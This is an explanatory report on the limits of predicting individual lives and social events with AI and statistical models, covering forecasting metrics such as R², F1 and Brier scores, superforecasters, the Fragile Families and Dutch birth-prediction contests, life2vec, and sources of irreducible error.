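# How far AI systems can predict society, and the risks of relying on their predictions

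## What it means to predict society, and how accuracy is measured

Predicting society means stating in advance what people, groups and countries will do, or what will happen to them. Public agencies already use statistical models for this in child protection, criminal justice, education and medicine, as Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. Intelligence services pay for forecasts of wars, negotiations and changes of leader. The best specialised language models now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). A government that plans to rely on such systems for advice needs to know how much of society anyone can predict at all. It also needs to know what happens after a forecast becomes known,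 because people who hear a forecast about themselves may act differently.

Here, a forecast is a statement, usually a probability, about an outcome that nobody knows yet. People disagree sharply about how well forecasting works, and much of the disagreement arises because they are talking about different tasks. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of flu. Predicting the number of cases in one city a few days ahead is much easier than predicting the next avian flu pandemic months ahead, yet advocates of a method will cite success at the first task as evidence about the second. It therefore helps to specify exactly who or what a forecast concerns and which question the forecaster is answering.

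### One person, a population, a one-off event

Births show how much the first two targets can differ. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) ran a contest for researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years (*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*). About 15% of the people in the national registers had a child in that time. Demographers had mostly forecast the birth trend of a whole population instead, by extending past patterns.

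A population's total is easier to predict than one person's outcome because chance differences between individuals largely cancel out. Suppose that each of 10,000 people has a 15% chance of having a child, independently of the others. Nobody can say which of them will, but the total will fall between about 1,430 and 1,570 in 95% of cases. The differences cancel only if people's outcomes are independent. A recession or a new child benefit shifts everyone's chances at once, and adding more people doesn't remove the resulting error. A statistician can therefore be confident about next year's births and still miss a change in the trend.

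One-off events are another kind of target. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) discusses questions such as "Will Bashar al-Assad be ousted from Syria's presidency by the end of 2016?" Such an event has no repeated past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and both Mill and Keynes doubted that a probability for it means anything. The usual reply is that every event is unique in some respect, so a forecaster always has to choose which past cases to treat as similar.

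If a forecaster gives Assad a 30% chance of falling, neither his fall nor his survival proves the forecast wrong. Accuracy can be checked only over many such forecasts, and only if they are stated as numbers. Mellers and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean better odds.

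### What will happen, what will happen if, and what an action would cause

An official who fears a riot in a city may ask for one of three kinds of forecast. A plain forecast predicts whether there will be a riot this month. A conditional forecast gives the probability of a riot if some other event happens, such as the mayor declaring a curfew. A causal forecast estimates how much the curfew itself would raise or lower the chance of a riot.

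The last two questions sound alike but can have opposite answers, because mayors tend to declare curfews when they already expect trouble. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) gives a medical example. A past hospital stay is a good predictor that a heart patient will die, but that doesn't mean keeping patients out of hospital would save lives.

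A conditional forecast is written P(riot | curfew), the probability of a riot among the situations in which a curfew comes about. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the standard definition of the causal quantity, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is the outcome with the action, Y(0) is the outcome for the same case without it, and E is the average over cases. Accuracy scores compare a forecast with what occurred, so they work for plain forecasts, and for conditional ones whenever the condition comes true. They don't work for causal forecasts, because only one of the two outcomes happens in any given city and the difference between them is never observed. A randomised experiment can estimate an average effect without bias, but without one, as Hernán and colleagues stress, no score computed from the data can show whether a causal estimate is accurate.

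### R² and F1

For quantities such as income or school grades, researchers mostly use R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

Perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and guessing the average for everyone has an R² of 0. For example, if three households have incomes of 20, 40 and 60 thousand dollars, guessing 40 for all of them gives squared errors of 400, 0 and 400, which add up to 800. A model that predicts 30, 40 and 50 has squared errors of 100, 0 and 100, which add up to 200, so its R² is 1 − 200/800 = 0.75. Cantrell and colleagues point out that R² can also fall below 0 when researchers fit a model on one set of people and test it on another.

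R² values are easy to misread because the errors are squared. At an R² of 0.75, the typical error is still half as large as it would be from guessing the average every time. At 0.2, it is only about a tenth smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

The share of people a model gets right is a poor measure for yes-or-no outcomes such as having a child. If the base rate, or overall frequency of the outcome, is 15%, a model that predicts "no child" for everybody is right 85% of the time but identifies none of the people who have a child. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the model flags.

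The best model that Sivak and colleagues tested on the register data had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%. In a group of 1,000 people, 150 of whom go on to have a child, such a model would flag about 175 people. It would be right about 96 of them, wrong about 79, and it would miss 54 parents. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two figures:

F1 = 2 × (0.55 × 0.64) ÷ (0.55 + 0.64) = 0.59

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two, and a model cannot get a good F1 by flagging everyone. If 15% of the group had children, flagging everyone would give perfect recall but a precision of 15%, and an F1 of 0.26. If 22% had children, the same rule would score 0.36, though it would be no better at telling who had children. F1 scores from populations with different base rates are therefore not directly comparable.

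### The Brier score

The standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, and lower is better. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains.

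The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster really believes that an event is 70% likely. Saying 70% leads to an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Rounding up to a bold 100% leads to 0.30, which is worse, and so does any other departure from the honest number to some degree. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. (The argument assumes that the forecast has no influence on the event.)

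Two variants turn up often enough to cause confusion. Brier's original formula adds up the errors for "yes" and for "no" separately, which doubles every score and makes the scale run from 0 to 2. The big forecasting tournaments used that version. More recently Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index for ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI and human forecasters:

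Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A Brier score of 0.09 becomes an index of 70, always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The index differs from the percentage of correct answers. Someone who said 51% for everything that happened and 49% for everything that did not would be on the right side every time but score 51. Rewarding forecasters by the index can also encourage them to exaggerate. On a single question, the index depends only on the distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 100%.

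### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster gives. Calibration lets readers take the probabilities at face value, but it is easy to achieve.

If 15 of 100 people will have a child, a forecaster who gives everyone a 15% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish the people who will have a child from those who won't. A second forecaster gives 20 of the people a 55% chance and the other 80 a 5% chance. Eleven of the 20 and four of the 80 have a child, so this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and the forecasts show who is more likely to have one. The second forecaster therefore has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.0875 compared with 0.1275.

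Meteorologists call this ability to sort cases "resolution". Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives the standard way to split a Brier score into a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes were to begin with. For the better forecaster above, that is 0 − 0.04 + 0.1275 = 0.0875. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that an analyst can always fix poor calibration afterwards, by relabelling the forecasts to match how often the events happened, but can't add missing resolution this way.

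Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model that predicted how widely posts would spread on Twitter. On average, predicted and actual spread agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.98, but for individual posts the R² was only about 0.34.

### Skill

Accuracy also depends on how hard the question was. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide written by meteorologists, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but has little value. Weather forecasters therefore report skill, meaning how much better a model predicts than a simple benchmark, such as assuming that tomorrow will be the same as today or using the historical average for the date.

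The Brier skill score measures the proportion by which a forecaster's Brier score is lower than the base rate's. The forecaster who sorted 100 people had a Brier score of 0.0875 against 0.1275 for the base rate, so the skill score is 1 − 0.0875/0.1275 = 0.31. R² for a yes-or-no outcome is calculated the same way. Cantrell and colleagues instead define skill as the R² of their best model minus the R² of a benchmark that uses a single predictor. For the height of 15-year-olds, the best model reached 0.62 and the benchmark, which used only each child's sex, reached 0.33, so the skill was 0.29.

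A skill figure means little unless the reader knows which benchmark the model was compared with. The machine-learning model's advantage disappeared when the researchers added the child's height percentile at age nine to the two-predictor benchmark, which then also reached 0.62.

### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

The human benchmark for forecasts of public events comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and began to collect predictions that could later be checked. Over almost twenty years, 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions, on matters from the stability of multi-ethnic states to the risk of war. Tetlock published the results in 2005.

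The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Harford repeats the famous verdict that they were barely better than dart-throwing chimps, though Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, that non-experts did even worse. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) caution in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the experts were anonymous, there were no public winners or losers, and the study gave participants little reason to try their hardest.

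In 2011, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, began a tougher test, in which five university-based teams competed to answer questions about world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and won by a wide margin every year. Because the project randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions, it could identify what improved accuracy. Training in probabilistic reasoning improved it by about 10%, and working in teams or prediction markets by about another 10%. Better statistical methods of combining the forecasts improved accuracy by about 35% over a simple average.

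The project also took the top 2% of forecasters at the end of each year, named them superforecasters and put them in teams together. Mellers and colleagues report that they stayed accurate year after year, across hundreds of questions, although some of the experts Tetlock's team consulted had expected the approach to fail. If the superforecasters had merely been lucky, they should have slipped back towards the average the following year, as the winners of a coin-tossing contest would.

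Superforecasters may have kept performing well partly because the project gave them a flattering title and very able teammates. Tetlock and colleagues leave open how well these forecasters would have done without the title. Either way, they can serve as a benchmark in later comparisons, which need a human group with a proven record.

The superforecasters' record is also evidence against the old view that probabilities for one-off events are meaningless. When researchers rounded the forecasts to the nearest 10%, accuracy fell measurably, so the difference between, say, 63% and 60% evidently carried some information. But the questions were about leaders, treaties, prices and wars, and each had a deadline and a clear answer. The superforecasters were not chosen for their ability to predict how a particular child's life would turn out.

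## How well individual lives can be predicted

Researchers have measured the predictability of individual lives mainly through contests. An organiser gives every team the same data, withholds some people's outcomes, and scores all the predictions in the same way. If many teams using different methods all predict badly, one team's choices are unlikely to explain the result.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

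The best-known contest of this kind ran in 2017, and *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported the results. The contest used data from the Fragile Families study, which follows several thousand children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried mothers. Interviewers questioned the parents when the child was born and the families again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also tested and measured the children at home, and at age nine they questioned the children and their teachers.

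Participants in the contest received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They also received the actual outcomes for half of the families. This made the task easier than real forecasting, because a forecaster working when the children were nine would have had no age-15 outcomes from the same cohort to learn from.

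Teams submitted 160 valid entries, many of them using machine learning. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.05, the typical error is only 2.5% smaller than if you guessed the average for everyone. The organisers had also asked an expert to pick four variables for an ordinary regression: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) measured at age nine. This regression did only slightly worse than the best entries, and better than many of the others.

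The entries were also very similar. For every outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth, so averaging the entries barely helped. All the teams tended to make poor predictions for the same families, such as those with a child whose grades were unusually high or low, or those that lost their home.

A low R² doesn't prove that social scientists are wrong about what matters in a child's life. Suppose that half of all families have a 4% risk of eviction and the other half an 8% risk, and that a model correctly places every family in its half. The model would be useful for deciding where to send help, since one group has twice the risk of the other, but its R² would be only about 0.007 because nearly all of the variation lies within the two groups. More than 750 journal articles had used the Fragile Families data, and Salganik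 and colleagues suggest that the understanding in those articles may be correct but incomplete. They also allow that researchers may understand child development rather poorly.

### From six outcomes to 484

Six outcomes are a small part of a life, and the organisers may have happened to choose ones that are hard to predict. In October 2026, Cantrell and colleagues, a team that includes Salganik, therefore predicted 484 of the things recorded at age 15 for the same families, again using data up to age nine. These ranged from how often the child ate breakfast to the household's income.

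For each outcome, the team tried up to 340 combinations of data scaling, variable selection and model type. With different settings for each, that came to as many as 15,160 models per outcome. The team chose the best model using one part of the data and scored it on another. The top result among so many models is partly due to luck, so scoring the model on the same data used to choose it would have made it look better than it is.

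The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the winning model did no better than guessing the average. The median skill, or gain over the one-variable benchmark, was 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict than others, but this was seldom because of the more complex models. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median R² was 0.35, but the median skill was only 0.06.

On the five outcomes that both studies covered, the automated results came close to the scores of the contest's winners. A specialist who works on a single outcome for months might still do better than an automated procedure. The automated results may also improve a little with the full sample, because the team had set aside half of the families for a final check and used only the other 2,121.

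Height and household income were among the ten most predictable outcomes, with R² values of 0.62 and 0.53. Both change slowly or in a regular way, and earlier surveys had already recorded each child's height and each family's income. Sex and relative height at age nine were enough to match the best model of height at 15. For household income, a single earlier variable (presumably income at a previous interview) also reached 0.53, so the elaborate procedure added nothing. It added little for body mass index (0.59, against 0.58 for one variable) or for whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the child with asthma (0.46 against 0.45), which stays true once a child has been diagnosed.

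Persistence probably also helps explain why outcomes about parents, with a median R² of 0.11, were more predictable than outcomes about the teenagers, with a median of 0.02. Many of the questions about parents had appeared in earlier rounds, but questions about dating or grade averages don't suit a nine-year-old. Persistence can't be the whole explanation, because parents were still more predictable when Cantrell and colleagues looked only at outcomes that no earlier round had measured. Adults' lives may also be more settled than teenagers' lives.

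### Who will have a child

The models may have had too few people to learn from, since the Fragile Families data cover a few thousand families. Sivak and colleagues tested this explanation with a contest to predict Dutch births, which are recorded almost without error. Participants used data up to the end of 2020 to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

In the first part of the contest, 147 researchers in 41 teams worked with a long-running household survey. It had more than 30,000 variables, including health, values, personality and plans for children, but the outcome was known for only 1,382 people, 395 of whom the organisers kept back for the test. In the second part, 12 teams worked inside a secure system with government registers on about 6 million people. The registers covered each person's income, job, education, housing, household, relatives, neighbours, colleagues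 and former classmates. The organisers used 70% of the people for training and tested the final models on about a million others.

The same team won both parts using gradient-boosted trees. This established method adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The winning register model used about 100 hand-picked variables and the software's default settings.

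| Model | Data | F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple demographic regression | registers | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Best model | registers | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Simple demographic regression | survey | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Stated intentions only | survey | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Best model | survey | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The demographic regression uses age, sex, partnership, education and existing children. Sivak and colleagues point out that the best models' F1 scores were three times as high, but this comparison overstates the models' advantage. The regression flagged only people whose predicted chance was above 50%, and few people have such a high chance based on age and family alone. The winning team on the registers instead chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1. Flagging everyone in the registers would have scored 0.26, more than the regression's 0.19. R² doesn't depend on a cut-off, and by that measure the best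 register model did a little more than twice as well as the regression. This gain is much larger than was typical with the Fragile Families data.

The row for stated intentions is the most informative. The survey had asked people whether they expected to have more children and, if so, within how many years. A regression on these answers alone had an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted models beat it. When the organisers removed all the questions about intentions from the winning survey model, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The F1 of a second model, whose predictors were selected from all the recent variables, fell from 0.71 to 0.54. So the thousands of other variables could not make up for a direct question about people's plans, at least with so few respondents.

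### Survey against registers

F1 depends on the base rate, which was 22% in the survey group and 15% in the register group, so the scores of 0.76 and 0.59 do not show that a survey of about a thousand people allows much better predictions than records on millions. The base rates differ because some people dropped out of the survey. The organisers knew the outcome for respondents who reported a new baby in 2021 and then stopped answering, but had to leave out those who had reported no baby before they stopped, because their outcome was unknown. People without a new child were therefore missing more often.

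The organisers corrected for this in two steps. They first used the registers to fill in missing outcomes in the survey's training group, which lowered its share of parents to 15%, and retrained the winning model. The model's F1 fell to 0.68. They then removed parents from the test group until the share there was also 15%, and the F1 fell to 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval (0.56 to 0.69) that includes the register model's 0.59.

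A more direct test is to have both models predict outcomes for the same people. On the survey's test group, the register model's mean squared error was 0.12 and the survey model's was 0.09, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The comparison slightly favours the survey model, which was trained on the same kind of respondent. Still, the register model did not predict better despite being trained on far more people.

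Training on more people would not have helped much either. When the organisers retrained the winning register model on samples of different sizes, its F1 was 0.50 with as few people as the survey had, and the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people. The survey model's F1 levelled off at around 1,000. However, adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 when the register model had been trained on the full 4 million people, while samples of 50,000 or 500,000 brought no improvement. But only about 88 people in the survey's test group had a child, so a difference of a few hundredths depends on a handful of them.

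Two of the register teams used newer methods. One trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on about 19 million life histories written as sequences of coded events. The other fine-tuned a small open language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on "books of life", short biographies in plain English generated from the registers. Both had an F1 score of 0.57, just below the winner's.

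Each biography included a sentence giving the prediction of a tree-based model, and the team reports that the language model's score was mainly due to that sentence. The biographies did worse without it. *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, by Satish, Hafner and colleagues, describes the same system and says that the biographies alone were enough to beat a simple demographic benchmark. The result is weak evidence against language models in general, because limits on memory and computing time kept each biography to about three pages, mostly basic facts and the person's last ten addresses.

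### A ceiling set by biology

Even a perfect forecaster would sometimes be wrong about births, because two couples can start trying to conceive on the same day and one may wait a month, the other three years. Sivak and colleagues used a five-step simulation to estimate how much of the prediction error comes from this kind of chance.

1. Take the age, partnership status and intentions of 1,231 women in the survey, and draw from them at random, with repeats, to build an artificial population.
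2. Give each artificial person a monthly chance of conceiving and an age at which fertility ends, both drawn at random from the ranges that medical studies have found.
3. Let everyone who has a partner and wants a child within three years try every month. Chance decides whether a conception happens, and then whether the pregnancy ends in a live birth, with odds that depend on age.
4. Give no births to anyone else, except for some accidental ones, which are handed out at random among people with partners who don't want a child.
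5. Fit a regression to part of this population, using only age, partnership and intentions, and measure its F1 on the rest.

Only those three facts and chance affect who has a child in the simulation, so the regression's errors are due to chance. A more flexible type of model gave the same result.

The ceiling depends heavily on how many births result from random contraceptive failure. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but many of these follow from using contraception wrongly or not at all, which might be predictable from other facts about a person. If only 1% of births result from random failure, the ceiling is an F1 of 0.96 for the registers and 0.94 for the survey. If all 17% do, it is 0.88 for the registers and 0.86 for the survey. For every 1,000 planned births, there would be about 10 accidental births that no model can predict under the first assumption, and about 205 under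 the second.

Most of the other assumptions make the artificial people more predictable than real ones. They never change their minds, their partners always agree with them, and they start trying for a child at once and don't stop. Nobody without a partner has a child. The simulation also leaves out job loss, illness and breakups, which can all change whether a couple has a child. The researchers therefore think the true ceiling is probably lower. But some of what they treat as luck might be predictable from genetic or medical data, which would raise the ceiling.

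The simulation behind the register ceiling assumes that the forecaster knows what everyone intends, but the Dutch registers contain nothing on intentions. The ceiling of 0.88 to 0.96 is therefore what would be possible if the registers recorded people's plans perfectly, and the best model of the existing registers would presumably fall well short of it. So the gap between 0.59 and the ceiling reflects missing information and chance that the simulation doesn't model, as well as imperfect methods.

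We don't know how much of this error better methods could remove, but some of the contest's results are discouraging. Very different models scored similarly, and combining them brought no improvement. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. To reach the ceiling on the survey data, a model would have to find between 83% and 99% of the parents without adding false alarms. The winning model found 66%, and the best model's share had risen by only eight percentage points over all the rounds of the contest.

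### life2vec and its successors

Some studies report more encouraging results. In the most famous, *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer called life2vec on Danish registers. They turned each person's records from 2008 to 2015 into a sequence of coded events, such as a month's salary in a certain job and town, or a hospital visit with its diagnosis. The model first learned general patterns from about 3.3 million residents. The researchers then adapted it to make specific predictions, mainly which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years from January 2016.

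The researchers measured life2vec's accuracy with a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares predicted and actual yes-or-no answers. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. life2vec scored 0.41, which was 11% better than the alternatives, which were actuarial life tables, logistic regression and two older kinds of neural network. The researchers also looked at five people who died although the model had put them among the least likely to die. Two died in accidents, and the others died of a heart attack, a brain tumour and cervical cancer.

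Savcisens and colleagues contrast their findings with the Fragile Families Challenge and conclude that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible", but the results support a more modest claim. Their Danish model scored 0.41 for deaths. The best Dutch register model had a Matthews coefficient of 0.52 for births, and Sivak and colleagues call its performance moderate. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because deaths at these ages are much rarer than births and the Danish team corrected its score for people whose fate was unknown. But 0.41 is hardly evidence that Danish lives are far more predictable than Dutch ones. The Danish model did even worse on personality. When it predicted people's answers to ten questions about how outgoing they were, its agreement with their real answers stayed below 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and on one question it was no better than chance.

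The study's more useful finding may be that the model's performance improved with each part of the records the team added to its training data. Health records and details about a person's employer both helped.

*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, May 2026) fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German household survey. The researchers expected the model to need fewer examples because its general training had already covered concepts such as apprenticeship and retirement. In the main test, the model received a life history up to a random point and had to predict which of 20 types of event came next and the person's age at the time.

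LifeSentence predicted the right type of event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a tree-based model and 52.9% for logistic regression. Its lead over the tree-based model was much larger when the age also had to be right, at 35.3% against 15.0%. When the next event was a death, LifeSentence predicted it in 29.8% of cases and the tree-based model in 10.3%.

Naming the next event is easier than the contest tasks, however, because the forecaster knows that something will happen, and many events follow predictably from earlier ones. The start of military service, for example, almost always leads to its end. An official usually wants to know whether something will happen to a person by a certain date, which is closer to what the Dutch contest asked. LifeSentence did less well on questions of that sort. When given an event that would happen, it misjudged the date by 4.2 years on average.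 When it had to list the events in a given future year, the overlap between its lists and the real ones averaged 0.43, where 1 means identical. It did closely reproduce the overall spread of ages at marriage, childbirth and death, which illustrates how much easier it is to predict populations than individuals.

Other recent models predict what people do or choose rather than how their lives turn out. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) presents Chiron, a model trained to predict behaviour in 25 domains. Its average accuracy in those domains was 0.52, compared with 0.43 for GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. In four domains that were not part of this training, Chiron scored 0.39 and GPT-6 Sol 0.37, so most of Chiron's advantage disappeared.

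### Untested methods, data and horizons

The largest gap in this evidence may be in methods. Cantrell and colleagues used only standard tools. They name TabPFN, a model trained on a wide variety of tables to make predictions from new ones, as a promising alternative, but nobody has yet tried it on their 484 outcomes. Within the contests, language models have been tested only in the tightly constrained Dutch trial, and LifeSentence was tested on an easier kind of task. According to Princeton AI Lab's *The Book of Life*, Salganik's group eventually wants to train models on millions of biographies, some running from birth to death, but is still some way from doing so.

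The contests also left out much of what one could know about a person. To protect privacy, the Fragile Families organisers removed genetic and geographic information, and the Dutch organisers withheld data on prescriptions, treatments and healthcare costs. Since life2vec did better with health records than without them, such data might well improve other predictions. None of these studies used digital traces such as messages, searches or phone locations. *Back to the Basics* (Engels, 2026) offers a little evidence on the value of such traces. It forecast people's mental health from repeated short questionnaires and phone sensors, and simple baselines did better than sophisticated models over longer horizons.

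Lives are probably easier to predict over shorter periods. Cantrell and colleagues looked six years ahead, whereas the models that US social services use often predict only weeks or months ahead. In the Dutch contest, the winning register model identified a larger share of the people who had a child early in 2021 than of those who had one later, and the share fell fastest over the first few months. This is partly because anyone who gave birth in early 2021 was already pregnant when the data ended. How quickly accuracy declines for other outcomes is unknown.

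The Dutch contest and the Fragile Families studies were in one respect easier than real use, because the models were trained and tested on people who lived through the same years. An agency has to train a model on past cases and apply it to later ones, and by then a recession, a new benefit or a pandemic may have changed the patterns it learned.

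## Why so much prediction error remains

The contest models may have missed so often because they learned badly from the data, or because the data lacked the information they needed. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that separates these two kinds of error. The researchers also interviewed some families from the Fragile Families study to find out what the models had missed.

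### Irreducible error and learning error

Consider all the people who look exactly the same in a dataset. A model has to make the same prediction for each of them, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the group's average outcome. Predicting one person's outcome therefore amounts to estimating an average. It goes wrong if the person differs from the average, or if the model has the average wrong:

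E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Y is the outcome, X is everything the dataset records about the person, f̂(X) is the model's prediction, and E(Y | X) is the true average outcome among people with the same record. The left side is the expected squared error. The first term on the right, the irreducible error, measures how much outcomes vary among people with the same record. The last term, the learning error, measures how far the model's predictions are from the true averages.

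Suppose that half the children with a certain record get a grade average of 2 and the other half get 4. The best possible prediction is 3, which is wrong by one point every time, so the irreducible squared error is 1. A model that learned from too few children predicts 2.5. Its squared error is 0.25 for half of the children and 2.25 for the other half. The average is 1.25, which is the irreducible error of 1 plus a learning error of 0.25.

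The word "irreducible" is a little misleading, because different data can reduce this error even though no model can reduce it with the same data. In the example, the irreducible error would fall to zero if one more survey question distinguished the two halves.

| Change | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| More people in the training data | unchanged | falls |
| More relevant facts about each person | falls | may rise |
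| More precise measurement of the same facts | falls | may rise |
| A better model | unchanged | falls |
| Less time between the data and the outcome | usually falls | no general rule |

Extra facts can make learning harder because they divide people into ever smaller groups. Even if each of the 12,942 variables in the Fragile Families Challenge had only two possible values, there would be far more possible records than people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, the model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 families. Adding questions to a survey therefore also requires many more respondents, or a good enough theory of which questions matter.

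Nobody knows how much of a model's error is irreducible, because that depends on the true average outcome for people with the same recorded traits. *As good as it gets?* (Anderson and Bjarnadottir, 2024) estimates it by imagining a model that knows everyone's outcome but must make similar predictions for similar people. If two students with identical records take jobs at $90,000 and $50,000, even this model will be wrong by $20,000 on average. Its error over the whole dataset estimates the lowest error any real model could achieve. The method comes with no guarantee, and it needs people who resemble each other. Few people do in a dataset with thousands of variables, so the estimate there would probably be much too low to be useful.

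If a model's error comes from a shortage of cases, training it on more people should improve its accuracy. In the Dutch birth contest, adding more people had almost stopped improving the register model's accuracy, so a shortage of cases probably explains little of its error. A different kind of model might still have learned more from the same records.

### What 40 families said

Lundberg and colleagues conducted 114 interviews with members of 40 families, focusing on children whose grades at 15 were much better or worse than the contest's best model had predicted. For comparison, they included some children whose grades it had predicted accurately. The main interviewer in each case didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades, and so had less reason to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

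Some of the errors came from events after age nine, when the model's last available survey was taken. Bella had a happy early childhood. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4, but she got 1.50 (Salganik and Edin, 2024, *The unpredictability of life outcomes*). Charles attended an online school, and in the term the survey asked about, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted an average of 3.15, but he reported 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

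For other children, the important facts were already true at age nine, but the survey did not cover them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents rebuilt their basement so that she and her mother could move in. She got 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04.

When surveyed about how close she felt to her mother, Hennessey chose the lowest of the four answers, "not very close". In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The model couldn't distinguish her from children whose relationship with their mother was merely distant, and predicted 2.71 when she got 1.25.

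Different things mattered for each child, so the interviews did not produce a short list of questions that would have fixed the predictions. One child had a landlord who built a gym in the basement for him, and another had a wealthy family in a different state as mentors. A survey that covered all such possibilities would be enormous, and each answer would apply to very few people.

These 40 interviews are limited evidence, because people can usually find a reason for a bad year once they know it was bad, and another child who lost a father might have kept up good grades. The interviews also cannot show what share of the total error comes from later events, missing questions or coarse answers. But they make it plausible that much of the error could not have been eliminated with the contest's data.

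### The same songs in eight worlds

People also influence each other, which can turn small differences into large ones. This is hard to study because history happens only once, so nobody can release *Harry Potter* again in an identical world to see whether it still becomes a hit. But *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported an experiment that did something similar with unknown songs.

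The experiment, Music Lab, was a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by obscure bands and download the ones they liked. The site assigned some visitors at random to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order and then with the most downloaded songs at the top.

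Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs are equally popular and approaches 1 if a single song gets all the downloads. The coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the eight worlds with random order, and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the eight with ranked lists. Among the people in the second experiment who saw no download counts, it was 0.19.

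Success also became harder to predict. The researchers measured this by the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. In both experiments, this difference was larger than that between random halves of the group that chose independently. Ranking the songs raised it by about another 50%, although this increase was not quite statistically significant. Cornell Alumni Magazine quotes Watts as saying that one song came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

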